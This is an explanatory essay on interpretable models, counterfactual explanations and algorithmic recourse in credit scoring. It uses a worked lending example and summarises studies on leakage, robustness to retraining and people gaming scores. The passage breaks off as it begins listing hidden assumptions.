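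In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. In a follow-up test on six large datasets, in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783. CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.770, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.716. These scores mean that out of 100 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower, TabPFN-3 would rank about seven more correctly than logistic regression. Using the less accurate model could therefore lead to more wrongful refusals, which would hurt applicants as well as lenders.

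In another test, with samples of only 750 borrowers, logistic regression scored 0.673, almost as high as CatBoost's 0.677, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.700. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 as the samples grew to 30,000. In the main test, TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. The benchmark included no additive models, so it probably understates what readable models can do.

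Bin Tareaf and colleagues included an explainable boosting machine (EBM). On their main set of features, it had an AUC of 0.843, and all ten models fell between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate model, a neural network, took about 19 minutes.

On a wider range of data, the EBM comes close to older opaque methods but not to the newest. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a regularly updated benchmark that gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points higher than another should beat it 91% of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). On 51 datasets, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 949 for a tuned linear model, 1,220 for a tuned EBM, 1,336 for XGBoost (another sum of small trees) and 1,957 for the leading neural network. The EBM should therefore beat XGBoost about a third of the time, but the leading network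 only 1–2% of the time. On average, the best method for each dataset had 21% less error than the EBM and 18% less than XGBoost.

Part of the gap in performance between readable and unreadable models comes from choosing the wrong readable model. In one of the tests in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932, close to the 0.974 of XGBoost, which is too complex to read. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. A lender would therefore have to try several methods, and those that search for very short models took much longer to train.

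Readable models can also help people correct their data, an advantage that benchmarks with fixed data can't measure. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

So there is often a trade-off, but it can be very small, and its size varies too much to assume in advance. This supports Rudin's weaker proposal, because a lender that had to report both figures could not simply assert that it needed an opaque model.

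### Concept bottleneck models

Scorecards and curves need features that people can understand, but the individual pixels in a scanned bank statement mean nothing to a reader. A concept bottleneck model handles such inputs in two steps. A neural network first estimates the degree to which each of several named concepts applies, and a simpler model then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone.

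Suppose the lender's network reads an applicant's statements and outputs 0.9 for "regular salary" and 0.8 for "often overdrawn". The second step might compute 2 × salary − 1.5 × overdrawn, which gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, below the threshold of 1.0. If an employee checks the statements and finds the account was never overdrawn, they can change 0.8 to 0, and the score rises to 1.8.

This works only if each number measures what its name suggests. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the network may learn to output 0.93 instead of 0.90 for "regular salary" when the applicant lives in a district where few people default. The lender would then tell applicants that their salary had affected the decision, when part of the effect came from their address. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model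 that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to predict that a person was male. Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make predictions worse, and even accurate concepts can leak.

One way to detect a leak is to compare how much information each estimated concept, Ĉ, and its true value, C, carry about the outcome, Y. There is a leak if the estimate carries more, written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used a similar measure on four model designs. The standard one scored 0.052 and two more elaborate ones about 0.1. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score does not prove that the concepts explain the decision.

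Forcing every concept to be yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some still gets through. Other designs deliberately add a route around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that removing this route can make predictions much worse, which suggests that the named concepts often leave out things that matter.

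### Images, free text and models that grow too large

Another way to classify images is to compare them with examples. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by matching parts of a photo to parts of training photos, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A person can see which parts matched, but not how the network judged them to be similar.

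Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. A lender could still use a language model to find an applicant's income, missed payments and debt in documents, and then apply a readable scorecard. Anyone could check the three figures and redo the sum, even though they couldn't follow how the language model found them. If the language model made the decision itself, the lender would need another way to explain it.

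Simple types of model can also become unreadable if they grow too large. Rudin cites the estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind, and warns that older methods of building decision trees may use 200 conditions where five would do. Billa and colleagues distinguish models people can follow as a whole, such as a small tree, from those they can read only part by part, such as an EBM. When an EBM has dozens of features, their combined effect may be hard to follow even if each curve is clear.

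A model with many rules can still produce short explanations. Rudin imagines a lender with hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". Any one of them justifies a refusal, so the letter to the applicant needs to mention only one that applies. But if three apply, an applicant who fixes only the one in the letter will be refused again.

### Readable rules with bad proxies or bad data

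A readable rule can be unfair if one of its features is a proxy, or stand-in, for something else. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute describe a hiring system that learns to favour people from certain schools because past executives went there. If the schools were all-male, the system would discriminate against women without using sex as a feature. A scorecard could show the points for each school, but to spot the discrimination, the reader would have to know which schools admitted only boys.

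Removing a sensitive feature may not close the gap in a model's performance between groups. In the heart-attack study, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed every term involving sex from the EBM, about a third of the gap remained. They nearly closed it by also adjusting men's and women's scores separately. Using a different threshold for each sex worked about as well, even for XGBoost, so reducing the gap did not require a readable model.

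Readable models can also learn from features that should have been left out. Many studies using this survey have reported an AUC of about 0.89, and all ten models reached it when their features included a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Both features often result from investigating a heart problem. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, far more than the difference between the best and worst models. A reader could see from the EBM's curves that the model relied on the diagnosis, but not that doctors may have made the diagnosis after the heart attack.

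## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A lender might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and £10,000 of debt, "If your income had been £38,000, we would have approved your loan."

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that decision-makers give people a counterfactual explanation after every automated decision, favourable or not. They wanted the explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result next time. None of these aims requires the person to follow the model's internal calculations, and the decision-maker can keep its formula secret.

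The idea comes from philosophy. In the 1970s, David Lewis analysed "if" statements by comparing possible worlds. "If Ann had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which Ann strikes it. Wachter and colleagues similarly look for the "closest possible world" in which the model gives a different output. Their counterfactuals describe only the model, so they don't depend on knowing what causes what. For example, if someone trusts Ann only because she is a Capricorn, it is true that they would not trust her if she had another star sign. This explains their trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

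### Which change is smallest

Several changes to the application would get the applicant a loan, so the lender needs a way to measure which is smallest. One way is to divide the change in each feature by a typical amount for that feature and add up the results. In the table below, the lender divides changes in missed payments by 1 and changes in debt by £10,000, and tries two divisors for income.

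| Change | New score | Decision | Distance (income ÷ £10,000) | Distance (income ÷ £5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income £8,000 higher | 1.0 | Approve | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| No missed payment | 1.2 | Approve | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Debt cleared | 0.9 | Refuse | – | – |
| Debt cleared and income £2,000 higher | 1.0 | Approve | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With the larger divisor, the closest counterfactual is a higher income, and with the smaller one, it is a record without the missed payment. The applicant therefore gets a different letter even though the model is the same. If the missed payment was someone else's, only the letter that mentions it would draw attention to the mistake.

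Wachter and colleagues suggest a divisor calculated from the data, the median absolute deviation. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £60,000, the lender takes the middle income, £35,000, and works out how far each income is from it: £15,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £25,000. The middle value of these distances, £10,000, is the divisor. A few very high incomes would barely change it. A feature that varies a lot among applicants gets a large divisor, so a big change in it still counts as small. The method fails when most people have the same value for a feature. If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the lender has to pick another divisor, such as 1.

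Dividing by how much a feature varies between people is also a poor way to account for how hard it is for one person to change it. Incomes vary widely, but few people can raise theirs by £10,000 at will. Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

### The search

With three features, someone could find the closest counterfactual by hand. For a neural network, a program searches for the input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

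λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, and f(x′) is the model's output for x′. The target output is y′, which for the lender is a score of 1.0. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applications. λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target matters compared with changing the application.

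The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on fixed data. The program starts from a random x′, calculates which small adjustments to the features would reduce the total fastest, makes those adjustments, and repeats until the total stops falling. It then raises λ and searches again, repeating this until the model's output for x′ is close enough to the target.

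Suppose the program may change only the applicant's income, and divides changes by £10,000. When λ is 1, the penalty for any rise in income outweighs the benefit of a better score, so the best x′ is the original application, with its score of 0.6. When λ is 5, the best income is £34,000 and the score is 0.8. Raising λ to 10 gives £36,000 and 0.9, and 100 gives £37,800 and 0.99. The answer gets closer to £38,000 without reaching it, so the lender must round up or aim slightly above the threshold to avoid advising the applicant to seek an income that still leads to a refusal.

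A network's output can rise and fall many times as its inputs change, so the search may stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The program must also limit its search to values that make sense. If it treats missed payments as a continuous quantity, it will find that removing two-thirds of a missed payment raises the score to exactly 1.0 at a distance of 0.67, closer than any counterfactual in the table.

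### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the method on data about American law students. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. For each of five students, they asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade.

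They first measured distance by adding up the squared changes in each feature, without rescaling. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. To prevent this, they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer answer. The values for students' earlier grade averages still made no sense. The search suggested −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, although American averages normally run from 0 to 4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so without rescaling, even an absurd change to them added little to the distance.

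Dividing each squared change by a measure of the feature's spread brought the grade averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5. Wachter and colleagues finally recommend a different measure, which appears in the published version. It adds up absolute changes instead of squares, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation. With squares, two changes of 1 add up to 2, while one change of 2 counts as 4, so the search tends to alter everything a little. With absolute changes, both add up to 2, and the search usually alters only a few features. In the experiment, it left every student's grade average alone and changed only exam scores and, for some students, race. One white student, for example, would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

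For both Black students, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score. This is evidence that the network treated them differently because of their race. The same network judged the three white students, but none of their final counterfactuals changed race. So a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight features. One woman's counterfactual was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The method changes each feature as if the others would stay the same, which is often false of people's health and finances. They defend this partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry need not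 affect the others. That is a good defence when someone wants to contest a decision, but cause and effect matter much more when someone wants to act on the explanation.

The abstract of the published article, *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*, refers to a "close possible world" and allows several explanations of the same decision. Dropping the idea of a single closest world is sensible, because which world is closest depends on how distance is measured.

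### The same search can fool a model

Researchers had already used this kind of search to attack image classifiers. By changing many pixels very slightly, they created "adversarial examples", photos that looked unchanged to people but that a network confidently mislabelled. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are formally equivalent, because both involve looking for the closest input that the network puts in a different class. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their results can be.

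If the same mathematics produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, something else must distinguish them. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes that the model must misclassify an adversarial example, which must also lie within a set distance of the original input. Suppose the lender would approve the applicant at an income of £38,000. The altered application is a counterfactual whether or not a borrower with those details would repay. If they would default, the approval is a mistake, and the altered application could also be an adversarial example, provided it is close enough to the original.

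According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), an attacker usually wants a change that people won't notice, which often means tiny changes to many features, while an explanation should change only a few features and do so visibly. Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial images work because they lie slightly outside the range of real images. A search for a close possible world must therefore find one that is possible as well as close. They doubted that counterfactuals could be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe what real images look like.

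### Offering several different counterfactuals

One counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it, for example if it asks for a higher income from someone who cannot work more hours. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed a method, DiCE, that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It minimises

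average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity term rewards sets whose members differ. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so identical ones score 0. The higher income and the removed missed payment are 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 apart on the lender's first measure, so together they score about 0.87. For larger sets, the program calculates the determinant of a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + D) for each pair.

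DiCE also replaces squared error with a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold. Squared error penalizes scores of 1.2 and 0.8 equally, because both are 0.2 from the target, although only a score of 1.2 gets the applicant the loan. For features that are categories, such as home ownership, DiCE counts any change as a distance of 1. After the search, it undoes small numerical changes one at a time for as long as the decision stays changed, so the person has fewer changes to consider. Users can also forbid changes to a feature or limit its range.

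Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, bail and two kinds of credit, with 500 cases from each dataset. Almost all its results were valid, meaning they were distinct and changed the decision, even when they asked for ten at a time. Methods without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures. On data from the lending company LendingClub, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features. However, its counterfactuals were further from the original case, and no setting can maximise both diversity and closeness.

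To estimate what people might learn from these sets of counterfactuals, Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple program that gives each new case the same result as the most similar example it has seen. With ten or fewer counterfactuals, it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as well as LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case and used 5,000 samples. Because the program stands in for a perfectly rational reader, the test doesn't show that real readers would do as well.

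Some of the results were more useful to auditors than to the people concerned. One defendant would have got bail if he had been Caucasian, and one person would have had a higher predicted income if they had been married. Neither is suitable as advice, but the bail result raises a question about racial bias in the model.

### Keeping counterfactuals realistic

A counterfactual can be close to the original and still describe a person unlike anyone in the data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a severely disabled applicant for life insurance to do more sport. Models tend to be less reliable where their training data contain few cases. If the lender's data contain almost nobody with a particular combination of income, debt and missed payments, its model may approve such a person by mistake, and someone who follows the advice could end up with a loan they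 can't repay.

Their method, FACE, chooses counterfactuals only from real cases in the data, and requires a chain of other real cases that leads there from the applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Connect every pair of cases that are close to each other, and give each connection a cost. The cost is its length multiplied by −log(density), where density measures how common cases are around its midpoint.
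2. Delete connections that nobody could follow, such as one that makes a person younger. The applicant can ask for more deletions, for example to rule out a change of job.
3. Mark the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a well-populated area.
4. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to any marked case, with the same kind of algorithm that finds the shortest route on a road map.

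A connection through an area with a density of 0.05 has more than four times the weight of an equally long one where the density is 0.5. The route with the lowest total weight therefore tends to avoid sparse areas, and it may not end at the case closest to the applicant. The route for the lender's applicant might pass through people who earn £32,000 and £35,000 before it reaches someone who earns £39,000 and got a loan.

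Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of increasingly similar zeros. It sometimes found no counterfactual under strict settings, and it found poor ones when they relaxed the settings far enough. These were illustrations more than tests, and none involved loan applicants. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes it as a hypothesis that such a path reflects what a person can do. Each point on the path is a different person, and none of them necessarily ever moved from one point to the next. A lender using FACE would also be showing one customer another's details, so it would have to disguise them.

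### Finding the best counterfactual can be infeasible

Many models, such as sums of decision trees, have no smooth output for the search to follow. For these models, and for features that are categories, programs often try many random changes and combine the most promising ones. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes another method, CFNOW, that first looks for any change that alters the decision and then improves that change. Methods like these usually find a counterfactual but can't guarantee that it is the closest.

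Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, examined whether any method could give that guarantee in a reasonable time. With 30 yes/no features there are more than a billion possible inputs, and each extra feature doubles the number, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. A program can still quickly find the closest counterfactual for a single decision tree, or for a weighted sum with a threshold, such as the lender's formula. For neural networks and for most combinations of several models, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Requiring the counterfactual to be realistic can make the problem NP-hard even for a weighted sum, if a neural network is used to measure realism.

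Finding a counterfactual that is nearly the best can be as hard as finding the best one. Artelt and colleagues proved this for yes/no features, using Wachter and colleagues' objective. No fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible value, even a million times that value, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, contrary to what is generally believed. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees, and models that compare a case with its nearest neighbours. The proof shows that any method with such a guarantee could also solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that is NP-hard.

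These results concern the worst case, and programs often do well on ordinary data. The results also leave open what happens with continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues conclude that researchers should mostly look for a good enough counterfactual instead of the best one. They add that some types of model may be unsuitable where an exact answer is essential. Missing the exact minimum matters little to the applicant, since changing a divisor from £10,000 to £5,000 already changes which answer is closest. But it does limit what a lender can honestly write. The lender can check that "an income of £38,000 would have led to approval" by running the model once, but for a neural network it may be impossible to check that "no smaller change would have been enough".

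### Properties that no method can combine

The counterfactual is true only if the other features stay the same, so the stated change would not work for everyone. An income of £38,000 gets this applicant a loan, but someone with that income, the same debt and two missed payments would score 1.9 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 and be refused.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied which guarantees a method can give. They wrote down nine desirable properties, or axioms, and proved that seven combinations of them are impossible. One impossible combination asks that a method:

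- always returns at least one explanation (success);
- mentions only values that the original case does not have (novelty);
- mentions only values that rule out the original decision, whatever the other features are (strong validity).

The conflict appears in a small model with two yes/no features that outputs A if both are no, C if both are yes, and B if they differ. The input "no, yes" gives B. The only new values are "yes" for the first feature and "no" for the second. Neither value alone guarantees a different output, because "yes, no" also gives B, and using both values produces that same input. A method must therefore return no explanation, repeat a value the input already has, or give up the guarantee.

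Amgoud and Cooper show that the axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Two consist of values whose absence would change the decision, one for a whole class of cases and one for a single case. The other three consist of values whose presence would change it, one for a whole class, one for a single case with a guarantee, and one for a single case without. Nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, produce the last type. It has the weakest guarantee, but it always exists unless the user forbids too many changes.

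They think people would prefer explanations that name what to remove, because these are shorter. If the lender recorded only whether an applicant had ever missed a payment, "you were refused because of a missed payment" would be enough, without listing alternatives. If the lender recorded the number of missed payments, it would not be enough, because two missed payments would also lead to a refusal. They base this preference on earlier research into how people reason, and did not test the five types on anyone.

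### Counterfactuals for text

Some lenders might ask applicants to describe their circumstances in writing. A search can raise an income by £100, but it can't change a word by a small amount and keep the text readable. Wachter and colleagues mention an early solution by David Martens and Foster Provost, which removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it as adult content. This shows which words the classifier relied on, but not what the writer could have added to change the result.

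Newer methods use a language model to rewrite the text. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built a system called iFlip that does this in rounds. A language model makes a small edit meant to change the classifier's decision, and the program runs the classifier on the result. The program stops if the decision changes; otherwise the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, the words that influenced it most, or a written critique of the last attempt. For example, if the classifier refused an applicant who wrote "I have been between jobs since March", the language model might first try "I have been looking for work since March". If that didn't change the decision, it might try "I have been in a new job since March".

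Because the program checks every attempt, a rewrite that passes is a true counterfactual for the classifier, even if the language model is unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. Using Llama 3.3 for the rewrites, a single request changed the classifier's decision for 41.6% of news articles, and iFlip with written critiques raised this to 90.0%. But the articles' similarity to the originals fell from 0.707 to 0.527, on a scale where 1 means identical. For film reviews, the success rate rose from 92.4% to 99.6% and the rewrites were slightly closer to the originals. Turning a sports report into business news takes more changes than turning a good review into a bad one.

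Stopping at the first success mattered because further edits sometimes changed the decision back. Wang and colleagues also asked three people to rate rewrites of ten news articles, and the raters preferred iFlip's rewrites to those of two other methods. With so few raters and only news articles, the result is weak evidence about whether a refused applicant would find such a rewrite helpful.

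## When a counterfactual is usable advice

The lender can truthfully tell its applicant that an income of £38,000 would have led to approval. That explains the refusal, but it may be poor advice. The applicant may have no way to earn more, or may reach that income and find that the lender has since changed its model.

### Changes the person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing actionable features. Income is actionable and age is not. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Their method looks for the cheapest action that the person could take:

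minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the application, a is a set of changes to it, and A(x) contains every set of changes open to the applicant. The method works for models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and it considers a limited number of values for each feature. Standard optimisation software can then find the easiest action or prove that none exists, which took less than a tenth of a second in the paper's tests. Other search methods may miss an action that exists.

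For example, the lender might assume that nobody can erase a missed payment or raise their income above £50,000. An applicant with three missed payments who reached that income and cleared all their debt would still score only 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, so they have no recourse. If the limit were £60,000, the lender could advise them to clear their debt and earn £56,000. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, because an audit will rate unrealistic changes as very difficult.

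The method also revealed a difference between models with similar error rates. Among several logistic regressions trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers, some gave everyone recourse and others did not. A feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted prevented recourse. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would let people recover with time.

### Side effects of a change

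The figure of £38,000 assumes that the applicant's debt stays at £10,000, but people who earn more may pay off some of what they owe. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income cuts debt by £250. The income adds 0.05 to the score and the lower debt adds 0.0075, for a total of 0.0575. The applicant needs another 0.4, so their income has to rise by about £6,960 rather than £8,000.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed calculating advice in this way, an approach known as causal recourse. It requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that show how each feature depends on others and on a personal term for everything else. The lender's equation might be debt = 22 − 0.25 × income + personal term, with all amounts in £1,000s. The calculation has three steps:

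1. **Abduction:** Work out the personal term from the real application. At an income of £30,000, the equation without this term gives a debt of £14,500. The applicant owes £10,000, so the term is −4.5.
2. **Action:** Set income to its new value, £36,960.
3. **Prediction:** Recalculate the features that depend on income. Debt becomes 22 − 9.24 − 4.5 = 8.26, or £8,260, and the score reaches 1.0.

A program tries different actions and picks the one that leads to approval with the least effort. Karimi and colleagues tested this approach, called causal recourse, on 50 people whom a model had rated as bad credit risks, using German loan data. Advice taken directly from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. In one case, a 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual advice, but only one year under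 causal recourse if he also borrowed $800 less. These differences depend on the causal model. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which and fitted the equations to the data.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If the applicant had to borrow £5,000 for a car to get to a job that paid £38,000, the score would be 1.9 − 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.85, and the lender would refuse again.

### When the lender retrains its model

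Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. If the weight on income fell from 0.05 to 0.0475, an income of £38,000 would give a score of only 0.905, and the lender would again refuse an applicant who had followed the advice exactly.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice stops working after a model is retrained. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on newer or corrected data, and checked whether the advice still worked. For some of the models they tested, the table gives the share of advice that failed under three methods: the search by Wachter and colleagues, actionable recourse and causal recourse.

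| Data and model | Wachter and colleagues | Actionable recourse | Causal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, 1978 to 1980: logistic regression | 98% | 97% | Not tested |
| Bail, 1978 to 1980: XGBoost | 0.5% | 0% | Not tested |
| German credit, corrected: logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| German credit, corrected: random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| German credit, corrected: XGBoost | 24% | 8% | 12.5% |

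No method was reliable throughout, and advice sometimes failed even when the model improved. The accuracy of logistic regression on the bail data rose from 94% to 95.4%, yet almost all the earlier advice stopped working. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites evidence that advice may also fail when developers retrain a model on the same data from different initial weights.

Advice that takes the least effort to follow is especially fragile because it moves a person just past the threshold, where a small change in the model can reverse the decision. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice requiring less effort is more likely to fail. Methods that minimise a person's effort therefore tend to choose advice that won't last.

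One remedy is to leave a safety margin. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR, which minimises

max over δ of [miss(x″, w + δ)] + λ × cost(x, x″)

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change to them within a set limit, and x″ for the application after the person follows the advice. The program finds the change in weights that would most weaken the current advice, adjusts the advice so that it still works after that change, and repeats. If the lender thought that only the weight on income might change, and that it would not fall below 0.0475, robust advice would be an income of £40,000.

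On data about small-business loans, 98% of ROAR's advice for logistic regression still worked after retraining, compared with 31% for Wachter and colleagues' method, and ROAR's average cost was slightly lower. On the German credit data, ROAR's share was 94%, compared with 54%, but its average cost was three times as high, which is hard to reconcile with Upadhyay and colleagues' claim that ROAR does not substantially increase costs. ROAR also relies on a linear approximation for neural networks, and 22% of its advice for a network trained on the German data failed even before retraining.

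Robust advice takes more effort to follow partly because it is designed for an unlikely worst case, in which every weight moves against the applicant at once. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) instead limits the combined change in the weights, and gives an algorithm that provably finds the robust advice requiring the least effort for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

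*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) mentions that a lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. This would protect applicants without asking more of them. But if the advice raised people's scores without making them more likely to repay, the lender would be committed to making bad loans.

### Improving the outcome or gaming the score

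An applicant could borrow £10,000 from a relative to pay off the debt on their credit file. Their score would rise by 0.3, but they would owe as much as before. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this gaming, because it changes the prediction without improving the outcome the model predicts. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the model, whereas vaccination would reduce the risk of infection.

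Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse aim only for acceptance by the model, so they recommend gaming whenever it is cheaper. ICR looks for the cheapest action that satisfies a different condition:

P(good outcome | application, action) ≥ γ

For a loan, the good outcome is repayment, and γ (gamma) is the confidence in repayment that the lender requires, such as 0.95. ICR recommends changes only to causes of repayment, never to its symptoms. If the lender knows the full causal equations, it can estimate the individual applicant's probability of repaying after the recommended changes. If it knows only which features affect which, it has to use an average for similar people.

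The improvement must also raise the model's prediction enough for the person to be accepted. If predictions after the action match the true probability of a good outcome on average, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where γ is that true probability and t is the predicted probability required for acceptance. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance is at least 0.9.

König and colleagues tested ICR on four artificial datasets with known causal relationships. In the three where gaming was possible, advice from the other methods improved almost nobody's real outcome. One of these datasets concerned job applicants' programming skill. The other methods' only advice was to make the applicant's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing website, look more active. ICR's advice was to get a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort.

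Applicants who only want the job might prefer the easier advice, and König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. The case for improvement is stronger in lending, because borrowers also suffer if they default. In practice, though, decision-makers seldom know what causes the outcome, and in hiring they may not even agree on what a "good" employee is.

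### When many people follow the same advice

Gaming also tends to stop working once it becomes common. Some programs post code to GitHub automatically every day. If enough applicants use them, activity on the site no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model will no longer use it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied whether advice remains valid after people follow it and the model is retrained.

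One of their tests used college admissions data and a model that predicted first-year grades. After people had followed the advice and the model had been retrained on the results, acceptances fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, but did not fall for ICR. König and colleagues had deliberately made gaming the easier option, so the test shows that such a drop is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

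They also proved that people who genuinely improve can still be rejected after the model is retrained. In an invented example, 55% of people with a degree are qualified for a job, and a company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to be less able to work independently. If they all got degrees, only 18% of them would be qualified. Once these people made up a fifth of the training data, a retrained model would reject everyone with a degree, including those who already had one. ICR didn't fail this way in their experiments, but a lender can't rule it out just by giving honest advice.

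*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls advice that keeps losing its effect "moving goalposts" and proposes designing the model and the advice together. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) points out that minimising each person's costs ignores the costs that recourse imposes on others. Altmeyer therefore rejects "first come, first serve" as the best policy. People who act early may get their loans, but their actions change the model that later applicants face.

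### Other hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identified several assumptions behind this kind of advice in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). One is that the model stays the same. The others can also cause trouble for the lender's applicant:

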